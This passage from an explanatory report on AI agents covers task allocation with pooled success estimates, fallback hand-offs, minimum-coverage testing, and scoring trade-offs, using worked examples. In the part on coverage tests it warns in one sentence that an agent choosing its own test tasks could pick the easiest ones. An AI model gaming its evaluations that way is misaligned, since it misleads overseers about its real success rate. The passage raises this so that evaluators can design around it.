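Another way to limit overclaiming is to supplement the agent's word with other parties' estimates. In Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, a central program assigns tasks using several parties' estimates of each agent's chance of success, including those of the agent itself and customers who have used it.

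Standard auctions for allocating tasks assume that the winner will complete the task, so the task can go to the cheapest agent. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of one data centre that charges £10 and always succeeds, and another that charges £5 and succeeds 10% of the time. If a completed job is worth £20, the first leaves the customer £10 better off, and the second leaves her £3 worse off on average.

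An earlier design relied only on each agent's own estimate of its chance of success. That can mislead a customer even if the agent is honest, because the customer and the agent may disagree about what counts as success. Other customers' experience can correct this. Suppose a customer has seen an agent succeed at 8 of 10 tasks, and another customer has seen it succeed at 25 of 50. Pooling the two records lowers the first customer's estimate from 80% to 55%.

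One party's report can now change who gets the work, which may tempt people to misreport. Ramchurn and colleagues make payments depend on whether the task succeeds. They prove that under their rules, truthful reporting is in each party's interest, the program chooses the allocation with the highest total value, and nobody is worse off for taking part.

In such a system, the program decides which agent should take a task, so agents have less need to judge this themselves. Suppose a success is worth £20 and a failure does no further harm. The agent from the five-level example costs £4 per task, and the generalist costs £10. At level 4, the agent is worth £12 on average and the generalist £5, so the program chooses the agent. At level 3, the agent is worth £4, so the program chooses the generalist.

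The calculation becomes slow as the market grows. The team's program handled 6 tasks and 50 agents within a minute but needed hours for 8 tasks and 70 agents. Pooling reports also cannot provide evidence about a level the agent has always declined.

### Hand-offs and minimum coverage

Handing declined tasks to a fallback can remove much of the conflict between performance and trustworthiness. If the agent declines levels 3 and 5 and passes those 200 tasks to a fallback that succeeds 70% of the time, the fallback completes 140 of them, bringing the total to 405 of 500. Fulfilled share and delivered performance for the agent and fallback together are then both 81%, compared with 67% if the agent attempts everything.

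If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, net value rises from 230 to 310, minus the value lost to hand-offs. Passing the tasks on is better than leaving them undone if each hand-off reduces net value by less than 0.4. The fallback must also be able to take at least 100 of the 200 tasks for total successes to match the 335 from attempting everything.

Refusing a task can change how well the fallback performs it. If the fallback's performance dropped by 7 points, as the clinicians' results suggest it could, the total would fall from 405 to 391.

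The agent has no track record at levels 3 and 5 because it hands off those tasks. A minimum-coverage rule could require it to attempt, say, 20 tasks at each of those levels. It would succeed at 8 level 3 tasks and 6 level 5 tasks, bringing its total across all levels to 279 successes in 340 attempts.

| Policy | Agent's coverage | Agent's delivered performance | Fulfilled share, with any hand-offs | Net value before hand-off costs |
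|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 100% | 67% | 67% | 170 |
| Declines levels 3 and 5 | 60% | 88% | 53% | 230 |
| Declines them but tries 20 of each | 68% | 82% | 56% | 218 |
| Declines them and hands them off | 60% | 88% | 81% | 310 |
| Tries 20 of each and hands off the rest | 68% | 82% | 78% | 282 |

Without hand-offs, the rule reduces net value by 12 points but provides some evidence. Eight successes in 20 attempts put the agent's true success rate at level 3 between about 22% and 61%. This is enough to reject the 88% suggested by its average, but not to show that the rate is below the 50% threshold.

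The evidence is more valuable if the agent's ability can change. If an update raised its success rate at level 3 to 70%, an agent that always declines that level would never find out, and would miss 40 points of net value in every 500 requests. Testing level 3 loses 4 points per 500 requests, so the gain from one such discovery over 500 requests offsets ten rounds of tests.

Someone other than the agent should draw the 20 tasks at random, because the agent could choose the easiest. Where failures are very harmful, the tests should replace real requests with practice tasks that have known answers, which give similar evidence without harming a customer. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the 40 attempts lose a net 220 points.

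### One score, a floor or two scores

A designer choosing among these policies can combine the two goals in a weighted sum, set a minimum for one of them, or report both and let the user choose. The best policy depends on how bad failures and refusals are. The next table shows the net value of four policies when a success is worth 1. In the last column, the agent hands declined tasks to the 70% fallback, and each handoff subtracts 0.1.

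| Levels attempted | Failure costs 1 | Failure costs 9 | Failure costs 1, refusal costs 0.5 | Failure costs 1, cheap hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 170 | −1,150 | 170 | 170 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 210 | −550 | 160 | 240 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 230 | −50 | 130 | 290 |
| 1, 2 | 170 | 50 | 20 | 260 |

A weighted sum of delivered performance and fulfilled share is simple to compute, and in this example any weight on delivered performance between about 40% and 79% selects levels 1, 2 and 4. But that policy is wrong when the penalty is 9 for a failure or 0.5 for a refusal, and the designer cannot tell from the sum which weight would correct it. Choosing by net value, as in the table, works better and suits routine work for which somebody can estimate the penalties for failures and refusals.

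When stakes are high, a floor on the success rate is safer, and it should apply to each level. A 90% floor at every accepted level limits the agent to levels 1 and 2, while a 90% floor on its average would also let it take 50 level 4 tasks. If each failure loses 9 points, those 50 tasks erase the whole gain of 50 points. Handing them to the fallback, which succeeds 70% of the time, would also lose an average of 2 points per task. The user needs either a fallback that succeeds more than 90% of the time or a refusal.

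When users have few alternatives, the floor should apply to the fulfilled share instead. A floor of 65% rules out every policy in the table except attempting all five levels, which is also the best policy when the penalty for a refusal is 0.5. The agent will then fail at a third of the tasks, so it should tell the user its chances of success beforehand.

Reporting both scores without combining them avoids choosing weights for someone else. Qi and colleagues recommend this for their five properties and add a test of *Pareto dominance*. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the five-level example, the generalist, with 75% on both scores, dominates an agent that attempts everything and gets 67% on both. It doesn't dominate the selective agent, because that agent has higher delivered performance, though a lower fulfilled share.

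The dominance test can give too much weight to tiny differences. In the comparison of 13 systems, GLM-5 passed 15 of 22 safety scenarios and Kimi-K2.5 passed 5. GLM-5 also did much better on social and ethical scenarios, and the two tied on reliability and on work under tight resources. Yet GLM-5 does not dominate Kimi-K2.5, because it passed 18 of 20 robustness scenarios and Kimi-K2.5 passed 19.

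Separate reporting best suits cases where handing off tasks loses few points, provided that the report gives coverage and success for each level. A customer then knows which tasks to send to the fallback, and she loses only the 20 points deducted for hand-offs, despite the agent's low overall coverage.
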